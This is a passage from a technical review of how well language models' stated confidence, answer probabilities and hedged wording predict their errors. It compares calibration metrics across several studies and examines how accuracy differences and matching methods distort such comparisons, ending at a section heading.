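The reasoning models were far better calibrated with almost the same scores, so higher accuracy can't explain the difference. But they may have remembered the life tables. Michael and colleagues used a language model as a judge, and it found strong evidence of this in about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. After they removed every reply with any sign of the tables, none of these three models had more than 45 replies left. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is a better test because it had 692 left. Its ECE on those was 0.037, compared with 0.084 for GPT-4o and 0.270 for Claude Haiku 3 on their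 own remaining replies.

It is also unclear what the label "reasoning model" means. On the law school puzzles, both Claude Sonnet models were right less than half the time, like most of the chat models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counts as a chat model, was right 96.5% of the time. These figures cover only 86 of the original 230 puzzles, because the study kept only questions that every model answered in a usable form.

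In another set, HaluEval, every model judged the same ready-made answers, which the prompt presented as the model's own. Of these answers, 52% were true, so accuracy was identical across models. ECE still ranged from 0.02 for o3 to 0.45 for Claude Sonnet 4, which gave an average confidence of 95.7%. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an ECE of 0.08, so a newer model can be much worse calibrated than an older one from the same developer.

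Only the two Llama models differ mainly in size. The 70B version had a lower ECE than the 8B version on five of the six question sets, usually by a few hundredths, and a higher ECE on LifeEval. This is modest evidence that size affects the calibration of stated confidence. The study doesn't report AUROC, so it provides less evidence about failure prediction.

### The effect of the response scale

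Researchers usually ask models to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested whether the choice of scale matters. They had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer questions from MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA without step-by-step reasoning, and varied only the range of numbers the models could use to state their confidence.

On the usual 0–100 scale, stated confidence was still as coarse as in 2023. Each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often, and 85% of those answers were right.

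Dai and Wang judge each scale mainly by metacognitive efficiency, a measure from psychology. It is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, divided by how well the model performs the task. A value of 1 means confidence reflects all the information the model had, and 0 means it reflects none.

| Model | 0 to 5 | 0 to 20 | 0 to 100 | 60 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
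| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

A scale from 0 to 20 was best for all six models and for a seventh that Dai and Wang added as a check. Raising the lower end to 60 did the most harm. The models continued to give numbers near 100 instead of spreading their answers over the new range, where 60 meant no confidence at all.

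The models also had trouble with unusual ranges. When the scale ran from 0 to 73, at least 71% of each model's replies were still multiples of 5. When it ran from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of replies were well outside the range. Even changing the top from 100 to 97 lowered efficiency slightly for every model, which suggests that the models treat the number 100 as special, apart from what it means on the scale.

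The advantage of the 0-to-20 scale is less certain than the table suggests. Dai and Wang calculate efficiency by counting answers above a cut-off of 0.9 or 0.95 after rescaling. On a scale from 0 to 5, only a 5 is above either cut-off, while on a scale from 0 to 20, both 19 and 20 are above 0.9. Part of the difference between scales may therefore depend on where the cut-off falls. Their formula for task performance also uses confidence, which makes the measure a weaker correction for accuracy than the original from psychology. The models' failure to adapt when the lower end of the scale is raised doesn't depend on these details, because it is visible in their replies.

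The same study gives a comparison across models, on the ordinary scale.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

These results support the original claim better than the 2023 table does. In both families with two sizes, LLaMA-4 and Qwen3, the larger model was more accurate and had a lower or equal ECE and a higher AUROC. Every AUROC is well above the 0.627 that GPT-4 averaged in 2023, though on a different mix of questions. The pattern is weaker between developers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than either LLaMA-4 model but had a higher ECE and a lower AUROC.

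*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models and found a similar result. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103. A human tester who got only 70.5% of the questions right scored 0.105, almost as good. Someone with that accuracy who gave the same confidence every time would score at best 0.208, so the tester evidently knew which answers were doubtful. Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence each time.

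### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

The most widely quoted calibration figures come from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test designed to be too hard for the models of its time. It has 2,500 questions, contributed by nearly 1,000 experts, on subjects from category theory to hummingbird anatomy. Models give an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The paper reports the root-mean-square calibration error, which is never smaller than the ECE for the same bins.

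The way the questions were chosen makes overconfidence almost inevitable. Contributors tried each question on several leading models, and the organisers kept it only if the models failed. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 80% confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. On an exam made of those 200 questions, it would have 80% confidence and no right answers. As *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, calibration depends on the set of questions as well as the confidence score. Models that weren't used to select the questions should be less affected, so calibration error would tend to fall with newer models even if their calibration were no better on other questions.

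| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | 92 |
| Grok 2 | 3.0 | 87 | 90 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1 | 84 | 88 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6 | 88 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6 | 82 | 89 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 | 91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 8.5 | 73 | 82 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4 | 80 | 93 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 56 | 96 |
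| Gemini 3 Pro, corrected questions | 48.2 | 49 | 97 |

The first eight rows are from the 2025 paper. The last two are from *HLE-Verified* (2026), which checked the exam's questions and answers, revised many of them, and then ran each model five times per question.

From GPT-4o to Gemini 3 Pro, calibration error fell by 33 points while accuracy rose by 38. The last column adds each model's error and accuracy, which gives an upper limit on its average confidence, because the root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. That limit has hardly changed, and it is slightly higher for Gemini 3 Pro than for any of the 2025 models. This is what one would expect if models had kept stating about 90% confidence while getting more questions right. DeepSeek-R1 is the only model in the table that must have been noticeably less confident, averaging 82% or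 below.

Phan and colleagues treat a high calibration error as a sign of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues object that a model can have either one without the other. For example, a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0% has no calibration error if all its answers are wrong and the largest possible error if they are all right, even though it hallucinates only in the first case.

Mistakes in the answer key also made the models look more overconfident than they were. On the questions that *HLE-Verified* revised, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 19.0% to 48.9% after the revision, and its calibration error fell from 74% to 45%.

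## Answer probabilities and other signals across chat models

Stated confidence tends to stay near 90% regardless of a model's accuracy, so it is a poor guide to how other signals behave. Plaut and colleagues tested answer probability in 14 chat models and found the first clear evidence that failure prediction can improve with accuracy even when calibration doesn't.

### Fourteen models on multiple-choice questions

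Twelve of the models were open, with 6 to 70 billion parameters, and the other two were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. The 21,407 questions came from five datasets: ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande (choosing which of two names fits a gap). The prompt had two phrasings, both telling the model to reply with only a letter and a full stop. Phrasing made no significant difference.

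Plaut and colleagues measured confidence as the probability of the answer letter. They looked in each reply for a letter followed by a full stop and, if there was none, for a letter alone or the text of an option. The models always wrote their most probable token. The prompt ruled out any working, so the measure reflects the model's confidence in an immediate answer.

At first, Falcon 7B often replied with only a full stop. Such replies are always wrong and easy to spot, so they made failure prediction look easier than it was. Removing a line break at the end of the prompt solved the problem.

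Across the 14 models, the correlation between average accuracy and average AUROC was 0.83. The correlation between accuracy and ECE was −0.21 (p = 0.47), and chance alone would produce one at least this strong about half the time. Most of the models were clearly overconfident.

| Llama and OpenAI models | Accuracy | AUROC | Other models | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.573 | Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
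| Llama 2 13B | 46.7% | 0.601 | Falcon 40B | 44.2% | 0.596 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 | Yi 6B | 52.1% | 0.668 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 | Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 0.635 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 | SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 | Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 | Yi 34B | 69.0% | 0.675 |

The correlation between accuracy and AUROC differs between developers. Among the Llama and OpenAI models, AUROC rises whenever accuracy does, and the correlation calculated from the table is 0.99. Among the other seven models it is 0.69, or 0.16 without Falcon 7B. Splitting the models after seeing the results exaggerates this difference. Still, Mixtral 8x7B had a lower AUROC than Yi 6B despite getting 17 percentage points more of the questions right, so AUROC must depend on more than accuracy.

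Model size predicted AUROC less strongly than accuracy did. Among the 12 open models, the correlation between parameter count and AUROC was 0.58. Plaut and colleagues suggest that extra parameters may improve failure prediction only by making the model more capable overall.

AUROC also varied with the type of question. It averaged 0.579 on WinoGrande and 0.678 on HellaSwag, although average accuracy was almost the same (59.3% and 58.3%). Plaut and colleagues suspect that AUROC was lower on WinoGrande because its wording is ambiguous. In one sentence, Neil tells Craig that "he" has to look after a child because one of them did it last time, and even some people might be unsure whose turn it is. GPT-4 Turbo still reached 0.777 on WinoGrande.

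The finding on calibration is less certain than the one on failure prediction. With 14 models, the correlation of −0.21 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.67 to 0.36, so calibration error could fall substantially as accuracy rises, or not at all. The interval for the AUROC correlation, about 0.53 to 0.94, is well above zero.

### Setting a threshold with 20 questions

To show that miscalibrated confidence is still useful, Plaut and colleagues let the models decline to answer when their confidence was below a cut-off. They drew 20 questions at random, chose the cut-off that gave each model its best score on them, and applied it to the remaining questions. This replaces the threshold formula, which works only for calibrated confidence. The table gives points per 100 questions when a wrong answer loses 2 points.

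| Model | Answering everything | Cut-off from 10 questions | Cut-off from 20 questions | Cut-off from half of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60.0 | 59.9 | 65.2 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35.2 | 47.3 | 46.5 | 48.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.1 | 4.9 | 15.8 | 15.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.7 | 26.3 | 27.0 | 27.6 |
| Mistral 7B | −29.4 | −6.4 | −1.5 | 0.0 |

Twenty questions worked almost as well as half of the data, while ten were less reliable and even lowered Mixtral's score.

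A model's score can rise a lot even when failure prediction is poor. Mistral 7B was wrong so often that it did best by declining every question and scoring 0. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain is better evidence of good failure prediction, because the model answered 39% of the questions and finished well above 0. When the penalty for a wrong answer was only 1 point, accurate models had little to gain, and GPT-4 Turbo's score rose only from 73.3 to 73.6. A cut-off can also lower a score, as it did with the same penalty on ARC-Challenge alone, where Mistral 7B fell from 41.9 to 35.2.

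### Eighty models and several signals

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared different signals in 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters. The test was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. One prompt asked for a short analysis, an answer letter, a confidence from 0 to 100, and hedged language if the model was unsure. Each reply supplied three signals:

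- **Response probability:** the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in the reply.
- **Stated confidence:** the number the model wrote.
- **Hedged wording:** a score from 0 to 1 for how certain the reply sounds. A second model, LLaMA-4-Maverick, gives this score after a program removes the stated number.

Response probability differs from the answer probability that Plaut and colleagues used. Suppose a reply has 99 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each and an answer letter with a probability of 0.5. Its response probability is 0.944, and it would be 0.950 if the letter's probability were also 0.95. The model's doubt about the answer therefore hardly affects the response probability.

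For the chat versions of Qwen3, Tao and colleagues also measured sample agreement, using ten further samples. Each cell below gives ECE, then AUROC.

| Qwen3 size | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Response probability | Hedged wording | Sample agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 24.8% | 0.663 / 0.526 | 0.579 / 0.570 | 0.356 / 0.763 | 0.334 / 0.628 |
| 1.7B | 39.9% | 0.499 / 0.584 | 0.539 / 0.616 | 0.337 / 0.778 | 0.299 / 0.698 |
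| 4B | 52.9% | 0.370 / 0.691 | 0.418 / 0.654 | 0.328 / 0.743 | 0.258 / 0.735 |
| 8B | 58.7% | 0.320 / 0.712 | 0.363 / 0.572 | 0.299 / 0.732 | 0.226 / 0.734 |
| 14B | 63.2% | 0.266 / 0.704 | 0.292 / 0.700 | 0.247 / 0.723 | 0.178 / 0.768 |
| 32B | 69.7% | 0.228 / 0.689 | 0.149 / 0.688 | 0.218 / 0.705 | 0.082 / 0.817 |

ECE fell with every increase in size for all four signals. For stated confidence, accuracy and ECE add up to between 0.90 and 0.93 at every size, similar to the pattern on Humanity's Last Exam.

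As model size increased, AUROC rose most clearly for sample agreement. For stated confidence, it rose up to 8B and then fell slightly, and for hedged wording, it fell from 1.7B onwards. In Llama 3.1, a second series with several sizes, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.599 at 8B to 0.638 at 70B and 0.712 at 405B.

High accuracy did not guarantee good calibration. The first four models in the next table are almost equally accurate, but the best calibrated one depends on the signal. Each cell again shows ECE, then AUROC.

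| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Response probability | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.176 / 0.748 | 0.074 / 0.684 | 0.166 / 0.748 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 78.7% | 0.131 / 0.727 | 0.158 / 0.652 | 0.122 / 0.752 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.5% | 0.177 / 0.721 | 0.091 / 0.707 | 0.162 / 0.744 |
| Grok 3 | 77.4% | 0.081 / 0.790 | 0.164 / 0.703 | 0.097 / 0.774 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 91.5% | 0.075 / 0.578 | 0.219 / 0.640 | 0.064 / 0.601 |

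GPT-4.1's ECE is more than twice Grok 3's on stated confidence but less than half of Grok 3's on response probability. Phi-4-reasoning is the most accurate of the five models and the worst at failure prediction. Its ECE on response probability is 0.219, which must come mostly from underconfidence because, given its accuracy, overconfidence can account for at most 0.085.

Tao and colleagues give examples of models that are accurate but poorly calibrated, or the reverse, and two of these examples don't match their full results. They describe GPT-4.1 as poorly calibrated on response probability, but its ECE of 0.074 is among the lowest they measured. They also describe Qwen3-235B in reasoning mode as very well calibrated despite a moderate accuracy of 67%, but its accuracy in the full results is 88.0%.

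### Post-training, reasoning and quantization

Tao and colleagues report that post-training improved both ECE and AUROC for all three single-reply signals in Qwen3. Their full results support this for stated confidence, but only partly for response probability. There, ECE was worse after post-training at all six sizes tested in both versions, while AUROC improved at five of the six. At 4B, for example, ECE rose from 0.324 to 0.418 and AUROC from 0.573 to 0.654. This fits the view of Plaut and colleagues that fine-tuning distorts the information in a model's probabilities without erasing it.

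Qwen3 can also work through a question at length before answering. This reasoning mode usually lowered ECE, but accuracy also rose by 14 to 30 points in all eight models that Tao and colleagues tested in both modes. Their comparison can't separate the two effects, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that reasoning improves confidence without needing higher accuracy. The AUROC of response probability is better evidence that reasoning helps, since higher accuracy doesn't automatically raise it. AUROC increased in all eight models, for example from 0.572 to 0.785 in the 8B model.

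These comparisons are less reliable because Tao and colleagues dropped unusable replies. They dropped 17% on average, and up to 5,000 of about 12,000 from Qwen3-0.6B. Reasoning models in particular sometimes reached the length limit before giving an answer. If this happened mostly on hard questions, dropping those replies made the models look more accurate than they were.

Quantization, which stores a model's parameters with less precision to save memory, usually made ECE and AUROC worse, but typically by less than 5%. Plaut and colleagues ran their open models in 4-bit quantized form, and this small effect makes it less likely that quantization explains their findings.

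### Hedged wording as a signal

Hedged wording, such as "probably" or "might", requires neither token probabilities nor repeated sampling. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* that it is also closer to ordinary speech, since people don't normally score their statements out of 100.

Confidence expressed in words still has to be converted into numbers. Tao and colleagues gave their judge model a few examples, in which a reply beginning "I think" scores 0.8, one that adds "I'm not really sure about this" scores 0.6, and "I don't know" scores 0. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) instead defines the confidence of a phrase as the model's accuracy when it uses that phrase. If a model is right in 70% of the answers that it calls "fairly confident", the phrase means 70%. This makes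 the phrase calibrated by definition on the questions used to measure it, so the value has to be tested on other questions.

Across the 80 models, hedged wording beat both stated confidence and response probability by roughly 10% on average on ECE and AUROC. The advantage in AUROC came mainly from weak models. For Mistral 7B, AUROC was 0.760 with hedged wording and 0.495 with stated confidence. Among models that answered more than three quarters of the questions correctly, hedged wording and stated confidence both had an average AUROC of roughly 0.75.

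Tao and colleagues explain why hedged wording appears to work so well in small models. These models often ignore the instructions, and the judge gives the resulting replies low confidence. Many of those replies are also wrong, so the high AUROC comes partly from badly formed replies, much like the stray full stops from Falcon 7B, and is weak evidence of how well small models express doubt.

Mistakes in the analysis may also affect the judge's scores, even though its instructions are to consider only how certain the reply sounds. The judge, LLaMA-4-Maverick, answers 78.7% of MMLU-Pro correctly, so it could recognise many wrong answers. Tao and colleagues tested it on sentences about everyday events, with phrases from "highly unlikely" to "almost certain", and its scores followed the strength of the phrases. That test doesn't show whether errors in a reply affect its score. A better test would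 compare the scores of right and wrong replies with identical hedging.

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Rudner and Cohan (2025) tested whether models' wording matches their internal uncertainty and found that it largely doesn't. Models often stated false claims assertively, and standard prompts helped only marginally.

### Calibration in the *Safetywashing* study

Ren, Basart et al. (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score, using the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models. They then correlated each safety benchmark with this score, reversing scales where needed so that higher always meant safer. They counted a correlation below 40% as low.

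The calibration analysis used MMLU accuracy in place of the combined score. It covered 26 open chat models and 27 pretrained ones, with the probability of the chosen option as the confidence, and measured both RMS calibration error and Brier score.

| Correlation with MMLU accuracy | Chat models | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| RMS calibration error | 20.1% | 2.5% |
| Brier score | 95.5% | 98.6% |

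The low correlation for calibration therefore refers to RMS calibration error. Because the Brier score also reflects accuracy, Ren and colleagues warn against using it to compare calibration across models. They didn't measure failure prediction separately, so the high Brier correlation is not evidence that failure prediction improves.

The result barely changed with other question sets or after temperature scaling. RMS calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in pretrained ones.

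The 20.1% for chat models is close to the result from Plaut and colleagues, who found a correlation of −0.21 between accuracy and calibration error, or 0.21 with the scale reversed. But the two results aren't independent, because 11 of the 14 models in the earlier study are also among the 26 chat models here, and both studies used MMLU.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from using different confidence signals. Xiong and colleagues used stated confidence to support their claim that calibration improves, but answer probability behaves differently. When a model is consistently overconfident, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. Plaut and colleagues saw no clear trend in ECE while accuracy ranged from 29% to 87%, so average confidence must have risen by roughly as much as accuracy.

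The same model can also give an answer letter very different probabilities depending on whether it answers immediately or after some analysis. Müller and colleagues found that the reasoning models gpt-oss and Magistral settled on an option early in their reasoning, after which one letter had a probability close to 1. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options, and their answer probabilities stayed more spread out and were at least about as well calibrated as those of their pretrained versions. These differences were associated with the developer rather than the size of the model.

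Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with size within one series of models, but a trend like this can disappear when a study mixes series. Ren and colleagues found almost no correlation between accuracy and calibration across 27 pretrained models from many developers. Differences in how these models were trained may outweigh the effect of size.

These correlations are also less certain than they would be if the models were independent of one another. The three Llama 2 chat models share a developer and much of their training. If that training makes them overconfident, a study that includes all three counts the same cause three times. Eight of the 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* are different sizes of Qwen1.5, and more than a third of the entries in the results of Tao and colleagues are versions of Qwen3. If the 14 models of Plaut and colleagues carried only as much information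 as seven independent ones, the 95% interval for the correlation between accuracy and ECE would widen to about −0.83 to 0.64.

Comparing sizes within each series partly avoids this problem. Plaut and colleagues found that AUROC rose with size in Falcon, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Yi, though by only 0.007 in Yi. Of Mistral's two models, the larger, Mixtral 8x7B, was 12 points more accurate than Mistral 7B, but its AUROC was 0.019 lower.

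## Comparisons with accuracy held fixed

Comparing model sizes within one series removes the differences between developers. But larger models in a series are usually also more accurate, and higher accuracy can lower ECE even if a model's confidence is no better at distinguishing its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

### How accuracy alone changes ECE

Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence q and gets a share a of them right. All its answers fall into one bin, so ECE is the gap between q and a. If the model is overconfident, a is below q and

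ECE = q − a

Each extra point of accuracy takes a point off ECE. The Brier score also improves. Each right answer has a squared error of (1 − q)² and each wrong one q², so

Brier score = a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q² = q² + a(1 − 2q)

which falls as accuracy rises whenever q is above 0.5. The table compares two models that always give a confidence of 0.95.

| Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
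| 60% | 0.35 | 0.3625 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.0925 | 0.5 |

The more accurate model has one seventh of the other's ECE, but neither model's confidence can be used to tell which answers are wrong. This happened in practice with GPT-4, which gave 100% confidence for every answer on GSM8K.

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* extends the result to models whose confidence varies. Suppose two models distribute their confidence identically on right answers, with an average of μ₁, and identically on wrong answers, with an average of μ₀. If both are overconfident in every bin, then

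ECE = μ₀ − a(1 − μ₁ + μ₀)

For example, suppose both models give 100% confidence to 80% of their right answers and 60% of their wrong ones, and 90% confidence to the rest. Mean confidence is then 0.98 on right answers (μ₁) and 0.96 on wrong ones (μ₀). Both models have an AUROC of 0.60, but ECE is 0.372 for the model with 60% accuracy and 0.078 for the model with 90% accuracy.

### Small models with nearly constant confidence

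Real models can come close to this. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* tests 11 chat models from three families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. Median stated confidence was high at every size, and the paper concludes that ECE fell with size because accuracy rose, not because larger models were more cautious.

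The table gives results on ARC-Challenge for two of the families. The recalibrated column uses Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds of each confidence by one number and adds another. The study fitted both numbers on 200 marked questions for each model.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE, recalibrated | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.022 | 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.091 | 0.492 |
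| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.015 | 0.554 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.026 | 0.579 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.655 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.030 | 0.516 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 0.224 | 0.031 | 0.544 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.509 |

For Gemma 3, accuracy and ECE add up to between 0.94 and 0.96 at every size. The 12B model's ECE is a tenth of the 1B model's, but the 12B model's confidence is still almost useless for finding errors. Qwen2.5 is a less extreme case, because its AUROC rose at the larger sizes, including on TruthfulQA.

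After recalibration, ECE no longer falls with size in either family. The smaller models could therefore gain most of the larger models' advantage in ECE by being recalibrated on 200 marked questions.

A comparison of ECE made after temperature scaling can still favour the more accurate model. Temperature scaling can't move a confidence from above 50% to below it, so a model that is always more than 50% confident but has an accuracy a below 0.5 keeps an ECE of at least 0.5 − a. Qwen2.5 0.5B got 22.4% of TruthfulQA right, which gives a minimum of 0.276, and temperature scaling lowered its ECE only to 0.283.

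Faults in a test that distort accuracy can also distort ECE. In the version of TruthfulQA that the study started from, the correct option came first in all 817 questions. Without shuffling, a model that tended to choose A would have looked accurate and therefore well calibrated.

### Three ways to match accuracy

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* proposes three ways to compare two models at the same accuracy.

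**Instance-aligned comparison** keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The two models have the same accuracy on these questions, so any difference in ECE comes from their confidence.

**Distribution-aligned comparison** keeps every question but changes how much each answer counts. If the stronger model has accuracy a_A and the weaker one a_B, the stronger model's answers get these weights:

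weight of a right answer = a_B / a_A

weight of a wrong answer = (1 − a_B) / (1 − a_A)

If the two models that always give 0.95 each answer 100 questions, the stronger model's 90 right answers get a weight of 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, and its 10 wrong answers get a weight of 0.4/0.1, or 4. They then count as 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones. Its ECE becomes 0.35 and its Brier score 0.3625, the same as the weaker model's.

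Weighting makes the result less precise, because ten wrong answers now make up 40% of it. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 100 weighted answers give only as much precision as 50 unweighted ones. The loss was smaller in most of the paper's own comparisons, where the median effective sample size was 90% of the original, but in the worst case it was only 14%.

**Candidate-aligned comparison** changes the task by pooling the two models' answers to each question and having both models judge the whole pool. If one model answered "Paris" and the other "Lyon", each gives a confidence for both answers. The share of correct answers is the same for both models because they judge the same answers.

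The paper applies these methods to three pairs of model sizes: Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, LLaMA 3.1 8B and 70B, and GPT-OSS 20B and 120B. It also compares Qwen3 with its thinking mode on and off, and GPT-OSS at high and low reasoning effort. The questions come from FreshQA and TriviaQA (open factual questions), GPQA Diamond (expert-level multiple choice), the reasoning part of LiveBench, and three science and computing subjects from MMLU-Pro. The signals are stated confidence, P(True) and agreement across ten samples.

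### What happened to the advantage of larger models

Across 40 combinations of model pair and dataset, the correlation between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE was −0.67, so a larger lead in accuracy tended to come with a larger apparent lead in calibration.

The next table shows the effect of matching on MMLU-Pro, the largest of the five datasets. Each figure is the smaller model's ECE minus the larger model's, in percentage points, so a positive figure means the larger model was better calibrated.

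| Pair and signal | Raw | Instance-aligned | Distribution-aligned | Candidate-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, stated confidence | +21.8 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5, P(True) | +13.5 | +5.3 | +2.1 | +8.8 |
| Qwen2.5, sample agreement | +7.3 | −7.2 | −5.8 | −0.8 |
| LLaMA 3.1, stated confidence | +28.8 | +15.3 | +17.4 | +19.0 |
| LLaMA 3.1, P(True) | −0.4 | −18.1 | −17.6 | −8.2 |
| LLaMA 3.1, sample agreement | +1.8 | −8.8 | −9.1 | −5.7 |

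For stated confidence, the larger LLaMA 3.1 keeps more than half of its advantage, unlike the larger Qwen2.5. For sample agreement, the smaller model does better in both families under every method. Accuracy therefore explains much of the raw advantage, but how much it explains differs between families and signals.

In the paper, a ranking reversal means that the model with the better raw score has the worse matched score. For models of different sizes, reversals occurred in 0 to 8 of the 15 combinations of size pair and dataset (0% to 53%), depending on the signal, the measure and the matching method. Reversals were more common where the models' accuracy differed by more than 10 points, but did not become steadily more common as the gap grew further.

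The rate reached 65% for comparisons of reasoning modes. For example, turning on thinking raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 70.9% to 85.6% and lowered the ECE of its stated confidence from 0.251 to 0.126. Reweighting the thinking mode's answers to 70.9% accuracy raised its ECE to 0.261, slightly worse than without thinking.

Many of these reversals are small enough to be chance, especially on GPQA Diamond and LiveBench, which have about 200 questions each. Of the 120 combinations of pair, dataset and signal, 86 showed a reversal in ECE under at least one of the three methods. Only 31 of the 120 passed the paper's stricter test, which requires the raw and matched differences to have opposite signs and 95% intervals that exclude zero.

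The GPT-OSS results for size also look doubtful. The full tables list the same matched figures for these models in the size and reasoning-effort comparisons, but a model's matched figures should generally change when it is matched to a different partner. The Qwen2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 results are better evidence about size.

The paper claims that raw ECE and Brier scores do not give a fair comparison between models of different accuracy. It does not claim that these metrics are uninformative, or that larger models or reasoning models are poorly calibrated. It tested only open models, and it leaves for later work whether the matched rankings predict anything useful, such as which model is better at choosing when to abstain.

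### How matching can penalise a calibrated model

Selecting or weighting answers by whether they were right can create miscalibration. Suppose a strong model gets 90% of questions right and always gives a confidence of 0.9, while a weak one gets 60% right and always gives 0.6. Both are perfectly calibrated.

If we reweight the strong model's answers to 60% accuracy, its confidence stays at 0.9, so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.30. Suppose instead that, out of 100 questions, both models got the same 55 right and the same 5 wrong. An instance-aligned comparison keeps only those 60 questions, on which both models have 92% accuracy, so the strong model's ECE is 0.02 and the weak model's is 0.32. Reweighting therefore makes the strong model look badly calibrated, while instance alignment makes the weak model look that way.

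| Two calibrated models | Strong model's ECE | Weak model's ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0 | 0 |
| Distribution-aligned | 0.30 | 0 |
| Instance-aligned | 0.02 | 0.32 |

Reweighting assumes that a model's confidence on right answers and its confidence on wrong answers would each stay about the same if its accuracy changed, as *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* states in an appendix. This is reasonable for a model that writes "95%" whatever the question, but a calibrated model that found the questions harder would lower its confidence on both kinds of answer.

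For a perfectly calibrated model, reweighting from accuracy a_A down to a_B produces an ECE of

(a_A − a_B) × (1 − (μ₁ − μ₀))

This is zero only if the model assigns confidence 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one. The better calibrated the stronger model actually is, the larger the share of its matched ECE that comes from the matching method.

This may account for much of the reversal in sample agreement. On MMLU-Pro, LLaMA 3.1 70B had a raw ECE of 0.050 for sample agreement, at 57.6% accuracy. Reweighting to match the 8B model's 31.6% accuracy raised the ECE to 0.158. Some increase was inevitable, so this is weak evidence that the larger model's self-assessment is worse. Qwen2.5's advantage in stated confidence also nearly disappeared, and that result is more convincing because both models were heavily overconfident to begin with.

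Candidate-aligned comparison doesn't penalise a calibrated model in this way, because the pool doesn't depend on which answers were right. Its weakness is that half the answers each model judges come from another model, and models tend to be more confident in answers presented as their own. The paper recommends distribution-aligned comparison as the default and candidate-aligned comparison as a diagnostic. There is a good case for reversing these roles when the question is which model is the better judge. Kadavath and colleagues used a similar design and found that larger models were better judges.

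### When raw ECE is the right figure

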